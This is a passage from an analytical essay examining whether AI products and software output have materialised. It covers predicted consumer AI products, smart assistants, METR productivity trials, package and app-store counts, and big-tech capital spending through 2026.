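| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits the results fairly well, but it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, and the researchers call it highly stylised. It implies that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, barely more than autocomplete already does. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must be helping with later stages too. Agents also increased files, commits and pull requests by far more than the formula predicts from lines of code, which supports the same conclusion.

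The limit applies only while human effort stays fixed, which is unlikely for long. A developer who no longer types code can spend the time on testing and review. In the simplified case, if AI output grows tenfold and human effort (H) rises by half, finished work goes up by 89%, compared with 26% when H is fixed. If H doubles, finished work is about two and a half times its original level. Once code is plentiful, nearly all the benefit comes from speeding up the human part.

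The limit would also loosen if AI output became a better substitute for human effort. With equal weights, unlimited AI output would double finished work at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and increase it eightfold at 0.75. At 1 or above, there is no limit. The limit would also disappear if AI could do the later steps without anyone checking its work, because no stage would then have to wait for a person.

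Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen. They think that once people can hand a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage over its competitors, so the decisions that matter move to a higher level, where people still make them. They also argue that society can choose to hold people accountable through law and custom, however good the models become. Demirer and colleagues, however, note that each generation of tools has taken over later stages than the one before, and they think the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow.

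How long human checking remains a bottleneck depends on why people still do it. If they check because agents make mistakes, better agents will need less checking, and AI that could do most intellectual work could presumably review a pull request. If they check because a court or a customer insists on a responsible person, checking could remain a bottleneck even after agents stop making mistakes. That demand for a responsible person applies strongly to hospital software and hardly at all to a free puzzle game, so checking should stop being a bottleneck for puzzle games first.

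## What became of the products that were said to be missing

Altair and Slatton both listed the products they expected to find, so we can check what became of them. Altair posted his list in April 2022, and Slatton posted his in February 2025. By then Slatton was happy with chatbots, translation, transcription and coding tools, but he still couldn't buy four things he thought would be fairly easy to build.

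The items on both lists are specific enough to check, though neither list is quite a forecast. Altair gave no dates and said only that he wouldn't have been surprised if the products already existed. Both men also picked products that seemed close to arriving, so their success rate is a poor guide to AI products in general. The table covers five of Altair's products and all four of Slatton's. Most of the usage figures come from the products' makers and date from 2025 or early 2026, so current use may be quite different.

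| Product | Available in December 2026? | First good version | How widely people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playlists of machine-made music (Altair) | Yes | Suno, December 2023 | Nearly 100 million people had made music with Suno by November 2025 |
| Summaries of papers, books and laws (Altair) | Yes | Chatbots, during 2023 | ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, for all purposes |
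| A Photoshop full of AI tools (Altair) | Yes | Generative Fill, May 2023 | Adobe's Firefly models had produced 22 billion images and other items by April 2025 |
| Self-driving cars that anyone can use (Altair) | In some cities | Waymo, open to all in San Francisco from June 2024 | More than 500,000 rides a week in November 2026 |
| A really different kind of web search (Altair) | Yes | Google's AI summaries, May 2024 | More than 2 billion people a month by July 2025 |
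| Simple AI photo editing (Slatton) | Yes | Google's Gemini app, August 2025 | 200 million edits in the first few weeks |
| Flashcards made automatically while reading (Slatton) | Partly | NotebookLM, September 2025 | No separate count |
| A feed of generated pictures or video (Slatton) | OpenAI's came and went | Sora, September 2025 | 1 million downloads in under five days |
| Expressive audiobooks (Slatton) | Yes, though listeners may disagree about the quality | ElevenLabs v3, June 2025 | Audible already had 40,000 machine-read titles in May 2024, in plainer voices |

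### Altair's five products

Four of the five products reached the public within about two years of his post, in most cases because the models got better. This is clearest for summaries. The GPT-3 models available in April 2022 could handle roughly 3,000 words at once, including their own answer, so most research papers didn't fit. A developer could split a law into pieces and summarise each one, but the model could then process a clause without the definition it relied on. In May 2023 Anthropic raised the limit for its chatbot Claude to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel.

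Readers differ on whether the summaries are good enough. Sarah Constantin doesn't love them because she worries that they will miss something important. One of her readers compared ChatGPT's summaries of long comment threads with the threads themselves and found the summaries quite good. But a person who checks every summary that way saves no time, so most users presumably don't.

Generating music with AI was also impractical in 2022. OpenAI's Jukebox, released in 2020, took about nine hours to produce one minute of sound, so an hour-long playlist would have taken more than three weeks. By early 2025, Slatton could listen to an hour of background jazz on YouTube before realising that AI had made it. People listen to little of this music relative to how much is available. Deezer, a French streaming service, estimated in 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks got about 0.5% of its plays, and that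 up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Udio, a rival to Suno, has also partly withdrawn its product. It stopped letting users download their songs in October 2025, when it settled a copyright suit with Universal Music.

Photoshop is the exception, because the AI capability existed before the product feature. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, announced the same month as Altair's post, could replace part of a picture to match a written description. Photoshop users got something similar thirteen months later. In between, Adobe trained its own model on pictures it had the rights to use, so that businesses could use the results with less fear of being sued. That delay supports the view that products lag because of the work that remains after a capable model exists.

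It is hard to tell how much of the delay in adding AI to search came from unreliability and how much from corporate caution. Google demonstrated a fluent conversational model in 2021, but didn't put AI summaries at the top of ordinary search results for most Americans until May 2024. Within days, one summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google reduced the kinds of searches that produced them. That month, FT中文网's column *AI's biggest promise for consumers remains just that* said it was unclear how much people were using such features. By February 2026, most US adults told Pew that they read the summaries.

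Self-driving cars have been the slowest of these products to arrive. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eighteen months before Altair asked his question, but the cars still aren't "widely available," as he wished. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, or about one for every 700 Americans. It also reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo also found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so the cars can be safer than people on average and still handle a rare situation badly.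 Vance anticipated this problem in an essay on worst-case performance. Regulators matter too, but here they were reacting to a failure of the cars.

Three of the seven items on Altair's full list (summaries, brainstorming help and a new kind of search) ended up largely in one product, the chatbot. Someone looking for three new apps could easily have concluded that little had happened. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported more than 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Meta had claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025. These figures aren't comparable, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and Meta's assistant sits inside WhatsApp and Instagram, where people can use it without having chosen it. They also can't be added together, because many people use more than one chatbot. Still, the May 2024 column's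 claim that typing questions into a chatbot was of limited interest to most people now looks wrong.

### What Slatton wanted and what he got

The photo editor that Slatton made to shorten his hair in an old picture is the best evidence on either list that a product can be missing even when the ability it requires exists. He needed inpainting, in which the user erases part of a picture and a model fills the hole with something that fits both the surroundings and a written request. He couldn't select the stray strands in Krea, the editor he tried first, so they counted as part of the surroundings, which is probably why the new hair came out wrong.

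He wanted only the controls of 1990s Microsoft Paint (cut, copy, paste, delete and a brush) with inpainting added. The closest thing he found was Dingboard, a program mainly for making memes. He made his own version in two hours with ChatGPT's help, and it gave him a haircut that looked like his real one. He offered to pay the cost of running the model plus 20% to anyone who would sell him a slightly better version.

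A seller would need more than two hours, because Slatton's program had only one user, who knew its faults and didn't need a bill or a help page. Photoshop had already offered the same function for 21 months, but in a program with far more controls than he wanted, and he couldn't buy a simple version.

Better models were part of the reason simple versions appeared. In August 2025 Google added a model to its Gemini app that edits a photo from a typed instruction. A user can ask for shorter hair without selecting the hair first, because the model identifies which parts of the picture are hair. Better models had thus removed the need for the selection tool that Slatton had been unable to use, which makes it harder to say whether he was waiting for a better model or a better program. Apple now also builds several editing tools into its devices, including one that removes unwanted objects and one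 that extends a picture beyond its edges.

Slatton's flashcard idea has done less well. People who use spaced repetition review each fact at growing intervals, just before they are likely to forget it. Slatton knew it worked but found making the cards too much trouble. He wanted a browser extension that would make them in the background as he read, follow his instructions about what to remember, and link each card to its source. Google's NotebookLM can make flashcards, but it doesn't watch what users read, so they still have to upload documents. A model that can make a card from an uploaded article could make one from a web page, so a lack of model ability is unlikely to be the obstacle. Slatton guessed that a few million people shared his problem, but he also called the product niche and thought it might support a "lifestyle business", which wouldn't usually attract a large company.

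The third idea was an app like TikTok in which AI generates everything and the feed quickly adapts to each viewer's taste. Slatton had a $100 charity bet on it with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear dismissed an audience of 100,000 as "tiny tiny" and proposed a million monthly users and visual content instead of text. Slatton had until mid-2027 to win, and in February 2025 he was surprised that he hadn't already won.

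Seven months later, two such feeds appeared in the same week: Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora. Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, although it was open only to invited users in the United States and Canada. An app growing that fast very probably had a million monthly users before the end of the year, though downloads don't measure this directly. If so, Slatton has won on a plain reading of the terms. Shear could reply that the app didn't last, since OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, reportedly to free computing power for other work. The technology existed and the app had an audience for a while, which suggests that running costs were the main obstacle.

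Slatton's explanation, fear of bad press and copyright suits, looks weakest for audiobooks. A narrator receives a book and sends back sound files, so AI could replace the whole job. Slatton thought no major laboratory would want to be the first to destroy a profession for a market worth less than $10 billion a year. Media companies also own the recordings a developer would need for training and are quick to sue, though Slatton noted that Suno had almost certainly trained on copyrighted music and launched anyway.

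The guess about bad press has a similar problem, because at least one very large company was willing to risk it. Amazon, which owns the audiobook seller Audible, began letting authors publish books in a synthetic voice in late 2023, more than a year before Slatton's essay. Audible extended AI narration to publishers in May 2025, with more than 100 voices. Amazon's early voices lacked range. In June 2025 ElevenLabs, a speech company, released a model that takes written directions, such as to whisper or sigh. On this evidence, the voices of 2024 weren't good enough. Slatton had said the same about the services he tried, but he looked for another cause because related products sounded better.

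### Google's speakers, Alexa and Siri

Home assistants are a harder case, because the companies that make them also build or buy some of the best models. In *Where's All the AI Magic?* (Battelle Media, June 2026), John Battelle describes asking his Google speaker how the San Francisco Giants were doing. It told him they were in fourth place in their division. He then asked Claude, for which he pays $100 a month, and got several paragraphs on the team's recent results, upcoming games and very poor chances.

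Battelle blamed economics. He argued that AI answers are expensive, that a smart speaker has nowhere to show advertisements, and that nobody will pay for a speaker subscription, especially if they already pay for a chatbot. He concluded that Google was "never going to export its Gemini service to its Home business", and that AI throughout the house would have to wait until costs fell by several orders of magnitude.

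Claude's fuller answer was not entirely reliable either. It listed the Angels among the worst teams in the National League, although they play in the American League. It also put the Giants last in their five-team division, while the speaker had put them fourth. By Claude's figures, the Giants were only half a game behind the next team, so one of the two answers may have been a day old. Battelle called Claude's answer "damn fine" and didn't mention the error or the discrepancy.

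His claim about Google was already false. *Welcome to the next era of Google Home* (Google, 2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. The first American users got it on 28 October, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. By December, Google was reporting that "millions of households" had access, according to 9to5Google's *Google says Gemini for Home is now rolling out ‘within 24 hours’*. Australia followed in April 2026, and Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) promised the basic upgrade at no extra cost.

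Battelle probably got the thin answer because his speaker was still running the old Assistant. Owners had to ask for the new one. If so, his complaint supports Gwern's reply to Altair better than it supports an argument about costs, because Battelle, who observes technology professionally, apparently didn't know that the product he declared impossible had begun reaching homes eight months earlier.

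He was closer to the truth about who pays. Amazon announced its new assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025 at $19.99 a month, or free with Prime. Since Prime cost only $14.99 a month, hardly anyone would choose to pay for Alexa+ separately. The bundle now covers all Prime members in the United States (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026). In Japan, where Alexa+ arrived only in October 2026, Amazon plans to charge 3,000 yen a month and again include it free with Prime (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026). Google likewise reserves its more advanced home features for a subscription, and includes them in its paid AI plans.

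At the invented cost of a fifth of a cent per request used earlier, a household that makes ten requests a day costs $7.30 a year to serve. Over five or six years, that could wipe out the profit on a cheap speaker, but it is a minor expense for Amazon if the customer pays well over $100 a year for Prime. Bundling therefore let companies cover the cost by charging for something else, without needing it to fall by several orders of magnitude.

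It is hard to tell how many people talk to the new Alexa at home. Amazon (2026) says "hundreds of millions" of customers use the new Alexa experiences and talk to it two to three times more than before. But that count may include Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's shopping assistant. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports Amazon's figure of more than 400 million users in a year for that assistant, so it could account for most of the total. Her headline also points to an obstacle that neither list anticipated, which is that a shop's owner can block a capable shopping agent.

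Adding a language model to a smart speaker doesn't automatically make the speaker better. Most requests are for lights, timers and music, which the old assistants handled by matching a phrase to a fixed command. These requests have one right result, and the user wants it within about a second. A model that answers complex questions well can still be a step backwards if it is slow to turn on a light. In August 2026, Morgan (2026), in *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*, reported that people still weren't happy with Google's version. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, describes a November update that made common commands faster and fixed faults in follow-up requests and in stopping music. By then, some users had begun to like it more.

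Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, gives an owner's view from 3 December. Every Google speaker, including the 2016 original, can now get Gemini, though the oldest can't use Gemini Live, which allows freer conversation. Grush found the experience rocky at first and much improved after the latest updates. One cheap smart plug stopped working, and a JBL display stayed on the old Assistant, which understood fewer of his questions than before. The switch applies to the whole household and can't be reversed. Google will shut down the old Assistant on speakers and displays in August 2027, almost two years after it began the replacement. Gemini on these devices is still officially in early access.

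Siri took longer still. Apple promised a more personal version in June 2024 and then postponed it. A year later its head of software, Craig Federighi, told the Wall Street Journal that Apple hadn't been able to make it reliable enough in the time it had expected. Apple released the replacement, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training Siri AI, and that it could answer complex questions in an early test. *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) calls it a huge upgrade. Unreliability was what first delayed the new Siri, and a better model helped fix it.

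Other obstacles remain now that the model works. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's October statement that Siri AI is unavailable in the European Union on iPhones, iPads and watches. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms. The statement doesn't mention the Mac, so a customer in Paris may be able to use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, a difference that the model's ability can't explain.

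In mid-November, Apple's new HomePod mini 2 still lacked Siri AI, and Apple had given no date for adding it. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) explains that the speaker has too little memory, with 2 gigabytes when Siri AI needs at least 8. After the update, the speaker will need a nearby iPhone or iPad for any request that involves the owner's personal information.

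## Whether AI coding tools have produced more software

Mike Judge looked at the quantity of new software rather than for particular products, as Altair and Slatton had. Quantity is easier to check because app stores and code archives keep counts. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he looked for a flood of low-quality programs in charts of new software releases from around the world, and found the charts "flat at best". He thought nobody could tell from them when AI coding tools had come into wide use, and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

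The expected increase in new software depends on how many developers were benefiting from AI tools. Suppose a share s of developers becomes k times as productive, the rest stay the same, and all the extra productivity goes into publishing new programs. Total output is then 1 − s + s·k times what it was.

| Share of developers who benefit | Total output if they become twice as productive | Total output if they become ten times as productive |
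|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 5.50 |

Flat charts of software output are good evidence against large productivity gains for many developers, which was the claim Judge was attacking. If half of all developers had become ten times as productive, the charts would clearly show it. But they would hardly change if only one developer in a hundred had, so they are poor evidence against large gains for a few people. They are also poor evidence against small gains for everyone.

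### Judge's coin and METR's trial

Judge was an early user of AI coding tools and liked them. He had just told someone that AI made him about 25% faster when he read a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and began to doubt his impression. He then tested it on his own work. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed himself.

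After six weeks, his median task was 21% slower with AI. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting. He could still rule out a doubling of his speed, since an effect that large would have shown up even in a small sample. OSnews' *Vibecoding* went further and said that "these tools don't work", which a statistically insignificant result from one programmer can't show.

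In METR's trial, 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

This result helped Judge's argument mainly by discrediting developers' testimonials, which made up much of the case for enormous productivity gains in 2025. METR had found that developers could be wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. The result was much weaker evidence about shovelware, because the developers in the trial were working on mature programs they knew extremely well, while shovelware would consist of new programs, many by people who had never written one.

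The tools also changed. METR collected data for its first trial between February and June 2025, then started a second in August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

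Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped more than these figures suggest, because the experiment had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

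An experiment can miss AI's speedup if developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the experiment, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the experiment measures no speedup.

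METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one. METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and thought both had overstated the gain.

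METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant the same task so that nobody could leave out awkward ones. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much AI helps overall, but it suggests that a measurement made with one model can be badly out of date by the time the next model arrives.

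### The reply that the data ended too early

Searls's main complaint about Judge's charts was that coding agents had been useful for only about four months when Judge published, and hardly anyone was using the agents yet. He had spoken to a manager whose team had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, but none of its developers had used the account in August. He also distrusted AI companies' usage figures, because a suggestion counts as accepted even if the programmer accepts it without reading it and then deletes most of it.

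Searls's second objection was that the number of new apps has no bearing on whether good developers work faster. He argued that one developer with one project was enough to prove the point, and used himself as the example. He had just made a piece of shovelware with about three hours of attention over two days. He said that writing it by hand would have taken weeks and that he wouldn't have bothered.

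Searls's account shows at most that some developers gained a lot, which Judge's charts couldn't rule out. It is also another developer's estimate of his own productivity. But the gap between three hours and several weeks is much larger than the error METR found, so Searls was probably faster even if he exaggerated. His remark that he wouldn't have bothered matters more for Judge's question, because a program nobody would have written by hand adds to the total amount of software.

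There were signs that a surge in new software had already begun. A programmer planning a follow-up to Judge's essay found that its app-store charts were stock images from a statistics company, and that the underlying numbers were behind a paywall. Another data service showed monthly releases in both Apple's and Google's stores rising by about three-quarters from around March 2025, though new public projects on GitHub were still flat. Santo found the essay's question "compelling" but not necessarily convincing when it came out, but by February 2026 he was writing that the shovelware was on its way.

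### Python packages in March 2026

Gallagher and Dimmendaal, of the AI research company Answer.AI, looked at PyPI, the public archive where programmers publish packages of Python code for others to reuse, which then held about 800,000 packages. The release of ChatGPT had no visible effect on the number of new packages. The number rose sharply in a few months, but spam and malware caused those spikes.

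Anybody can upload an empty package, so Gallagher and Dimmendaal also looked at packages that people use. They took the 15,000 most downloaded in December 2025, grouped them by the year they first appeared, and counted how many updates the median package in each group received in its first 12 months. The median rose from 6 for packages released in 2014 to 13 for those released after ChatGPT. Most of that rise can't be due to AI, because the median had already reached 10 by 2019. Programmers were also adopting tools that publish updates automatically, which may explain much of the trend. As before, packages got fewer updates as they aged.

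The one large effect was in packages about AI. Among the more popular half of the sample, AI packages created after ChatGPT's release got 21 to 26 updates in their first year, against about 10 for the rest. People who build AI tools may be better at using them. Investors may also be paying for more work on AI packages, which could explain the extra updates even if developers are no faster. Gallagher and Dimmendaal couldn't say which mattered more. AI packages rose from 13% of the sampled packages created in 2021 to 37% of those created in 2024.

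They concluded that developers as a whole were not 10 or 100 times as productive, and that few individual developers, if any, were. The table above supports this. But the second test sampled the most downloaded packages, which are almost the opposite of shovelware. Packages also need time to attract downloads, so the test couldn't have detected a surge that was just starting.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal published the study on 12 March 2026. In April they added a note reporting that programmers had created more than 25,000 new packages in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025. That count, from the same month the study was published, overturned its main finding. One month may be a fluke or another wave of spam, and they were curious whether the increase would last.

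### New apps in Apple's store

The number of new apps on the App Store fell between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. The Information reported an 84% increase for the first quarter of 2026, when 235,800 new apps were added. By the end of June, the year's total was about 560,000, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

The 84% figure is open to dispute. *AI Drives 60% App Release Surge Despite Doom Predictions* cites estimates from the tracking firm Appfigures of an 80% increase for the same quarter on Apple's devices, or 60% when Google's store is included. Appfigures also reported a smaller rise for 2025, of 24% to 557,000. Trackers count apps in different ways, so gaps of this size are not surprising.

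Comparing with the first quarter of 2025 makes the jump look more sudden than it was. An 84% rise to 235,800 implies about 128,000 new apps in that quarter. The other three quarters of 2025 must have averaged about 157,000, so the increase over a typical recent quarter was closer to 50%. That is still very fast growth, but some of the 84% rise had already happened when Judge was writing.

The evidence for an effect of AI is the sudden reversal of an eight-year decline in new apps, not the total number. Appfigures' record year was 2016, when about a million new apps were released without any help from coding agents. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will finish only slightly above that record.

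Much of the new software is the kind Judge was looking for. Naavik, a games research firm, found that board games grew most on Apple's devices, followed by puzzle games, and that the new titles were generally simple enough for an inexperienced developer to make with AI. Steam, where Judge had looked for his 10,000 Tetris clones, now gets more than 20,000 new games a year, according to Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve’s Steam*. The article quotes a complaint that about a third of the demos at a recent Steam festival seemed to contain AI-made art or other content. That share doesn't measure the use of coding tools, because a game with AI-made art can have hand-written code.

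App Store downloads stayed nearly flat while the number of new apps rose sharply, and Demirer and colleagues found the same for the early use of new apps. This doesn't support Judge's argument, because he asked why there wasn't more shovelware, which is low-effort software by definition, and not whether people liked it. It may well be true that nobody wants the new apps, but that is a different argument from Judge's.

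### Registries, GitHub and the suite built in twelve days

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) provides the broadest count so far. It covers four package archives, including PyPI and crates.io, the equivalent of PyPI for the programming language Rust. It splits the record at two dates, the release of ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025. The table gives the average yearly growth in new packages.

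| Archive | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io | 39% | 19% | 123% |

The number of new Rust packages doubles in about four years at 19% annual growth, and in about ten months at 123%. On PyPI, growth only returned to roughly its rate before ChatGPT. Both archives grew more slowly in the two years when programmers had chatbots but not agents, so Judge was right about the period his charts mostly covered.

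Malo and colleagues tried to remove junk before testing for a change in trend. On PyPI, for example, they kept only projects that had a second release within 90 days. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the monthly counts, which makes steady percentage growth appear as a straight line, and let its slope change at each of the two dates. The slope became steeper after February 2025 in all four archives. It still did when they moved that date by a few months in either direction, but the best-fitting date was different for each archive. A single event that affected all programmers at once would have produced dates closer together, though programmers in different languages may have taken up agents at different times.

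Activity on GitHub also rose. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded new code 80% more often than a year earlier, compared with a usual annual increase of 15%. Uploads rose in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. On Hacker News, posts where people share something they made rose from 823 a month in early 2022 to an average of 3,846 a month over the latest year. They now make up 12.9% of all stories on the site, up from 3.3%.

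Counts like these give unfinished and finished software equal weight. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the developers of an open-source project called the Craft suite created 12 applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Within 12 days of public work, the suite had more than 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the saved changes credited an AI as co-author. These applications count as 12 new projects on GitHub, but the developers described nine as early test versions and three as less advanced than that. They rated the median application 50% ready for real work. The suite is very little evidence that people can produce a finished Photoshop, although it shows how fast they can now produce code.

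### Why the counts can't show the cause

The timing suggests that coding agents caused much of the growth, but this evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment, so anything else that changed around February 2025 could have contributed. Malo and colleagues mention hiring, interest rates, US taxation of software development, spam, and changes in the archives' rules.

The number of programmers also grew. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. If twice as many people each publish one app, the total doubles without anyone becoming more productive. Many of the newcomers may have started because AI made programming easier, in which case AI did produce the extra software. But their apps still wouldn't be evidence that experienced developers work faster, which was the claim Judge set out to test.

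Coding agents often add a line naming themselves as an author when they save a change to a project, and these credits offer more direct evidence. Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public changes with such credits in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. Because the line is optional, the count is a poor measure of how much code AI writes. It also doesn't show what people would have written without AI.

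Demirer and colleagues came closer to a causal answer by following individual developers before and after they adopted a tool. They found a far smaller rise in releases than in code. Their estimates are reasonably consistent with the public totals, which have risen a lot because existing developers publish somewhat more and many new people have started publishing.

### The tools nobody publishes

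Public counts also leave out most of the software that firms write for themselves, and a firm can use AI to write a lot of code without adding an app to a store. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code in them. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved.

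Smaller organisations have more reason than before to build their own tools. According to Malo and colleagues, building makes sense when the cost of writing, checking, running and maintaining a tool, plus the expected cost of its failures, is less than the cost of buying one. Suppose a ten-person team pays $15 per person a month for a screen recorder, or $5,400 over three years. With an agent's help, its own version might cost $600 to write, $1,000 to test and $800 a year to maintain, with a 5% chance of a failure that costs $10,000. The expected total is $4,500, so building is cheaper. If maintenance costs $1,200 a year instead, the total is $5,700 and buying is cheaper. In either case, reducing the cost of writing the code could save at most $600.

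If many teams built their own software instead of buying it, public counts could understate the amount of new software, and sales of simple programs might even fall. The evidence for a large shift is mixed. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents let it build its own version, though a single such decision in a large company is enough for a "yes". In a separate survey of developers, only 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid supplier, while 77.3% said they were writing small scripts.

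National accounts don't yet show a shift toward software that American firms build for themselves. Its share of software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose. But government statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure wouldn't change if the same staff produced twice as many tools for the same wages.

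Hidden software could be used to explain any flat chart, whether or not that software exists, so evidence from inside firms is useful. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used private records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more code needed revision. These findings make a huge stock of hidden software less likely, at least in firms like these.

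### What made Judge's question a fair test

Judge's version of "Where's all the AI?" was much better specified than most. He named the software that should exist, said where to look for it, and explained why the tools should have produced it. He also chose shovelware, which needs little polish and can be released without waiting for a hospital to adopt it or a factory to be redesigned, so several of the usual excuses for a missing product don't apply. If coding tools had made most developers several times as productive by early 2025, his charts would very probably have shown it, so it was reasonable to conclude that they hadn't.

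His mistake was applying the charts to the present. His claim that "nobody is shipping more than before" was about September 2025, but it relied largely on data from the spring, and the tools had improved a great deal in between. Gallagher and Dimmendaal had newer and better data, but their main result held for only a few weeks. Both findings were roughly correct for the dates their data covered.

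A sceptic could have guarded against this by saying in advance when to look again and what number would change their view. For example, Judge might have said in September 2025 that he would change his mind if the number of new apps rose by half within a year. Either tracker's figures would have met that condition by the following March.

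## What large firms' spending on AI can and cannot show

Four technology firms plan to spend more than $700 billion in a single year on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. This makes it harder to explain a missing product by saying that hardly anyone has tried to build it, as people who believed in fast progress could in 2022.

This capital spending affects the argument from absence in three ways. It is evidence of what well-informed firms expect from AI. It makes the absence of some products harder to explain away. It also lets firms put AI in front of people who never asked for it, so the presence of an AI feature is weaker evidence than it once was.

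### What the four firms plan to spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the spending plans that the firms gave investors with their quarterly results:

| Firm | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
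| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. That total is approximate because Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its figure may cover different months from the others. The total also includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending plans during the year. In July, Meta (2026) still expected to spend $130–145 billion. Alphabet raised its plan that month to well above the $187.8 billion that analysts had predicted on average, according to S&P Global (2026), and about 60% of Alphabet's spending was for servers.

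The spending has started to reduce the firms' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald puts the four firms' combined total at about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

### What the spending shows about expectations

During the pandemic, somebody told Cotra that Gwern thought people had applied machine learning to almost nothing, because too few programmers could do it. Cotra agreed that people hadn't put in the work, but she took firms' lack of spending on it as a sign that it wouldn't have been hugely profitable. If it had been, she reasoned, firms would have moved more programmers to it from other jobs.

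Gwern mostly agreed, but he thought that automating one task gains a firm little while few of the tasks around it are automated, and that many organisations are too incompetent to restructure themselves. Remote work had turned out to be possible in many jobs where people had sworn it wasn't, but firms didn't try it until a pandemic forced them to. Cotra accepted that this explained a lot of the missing products.

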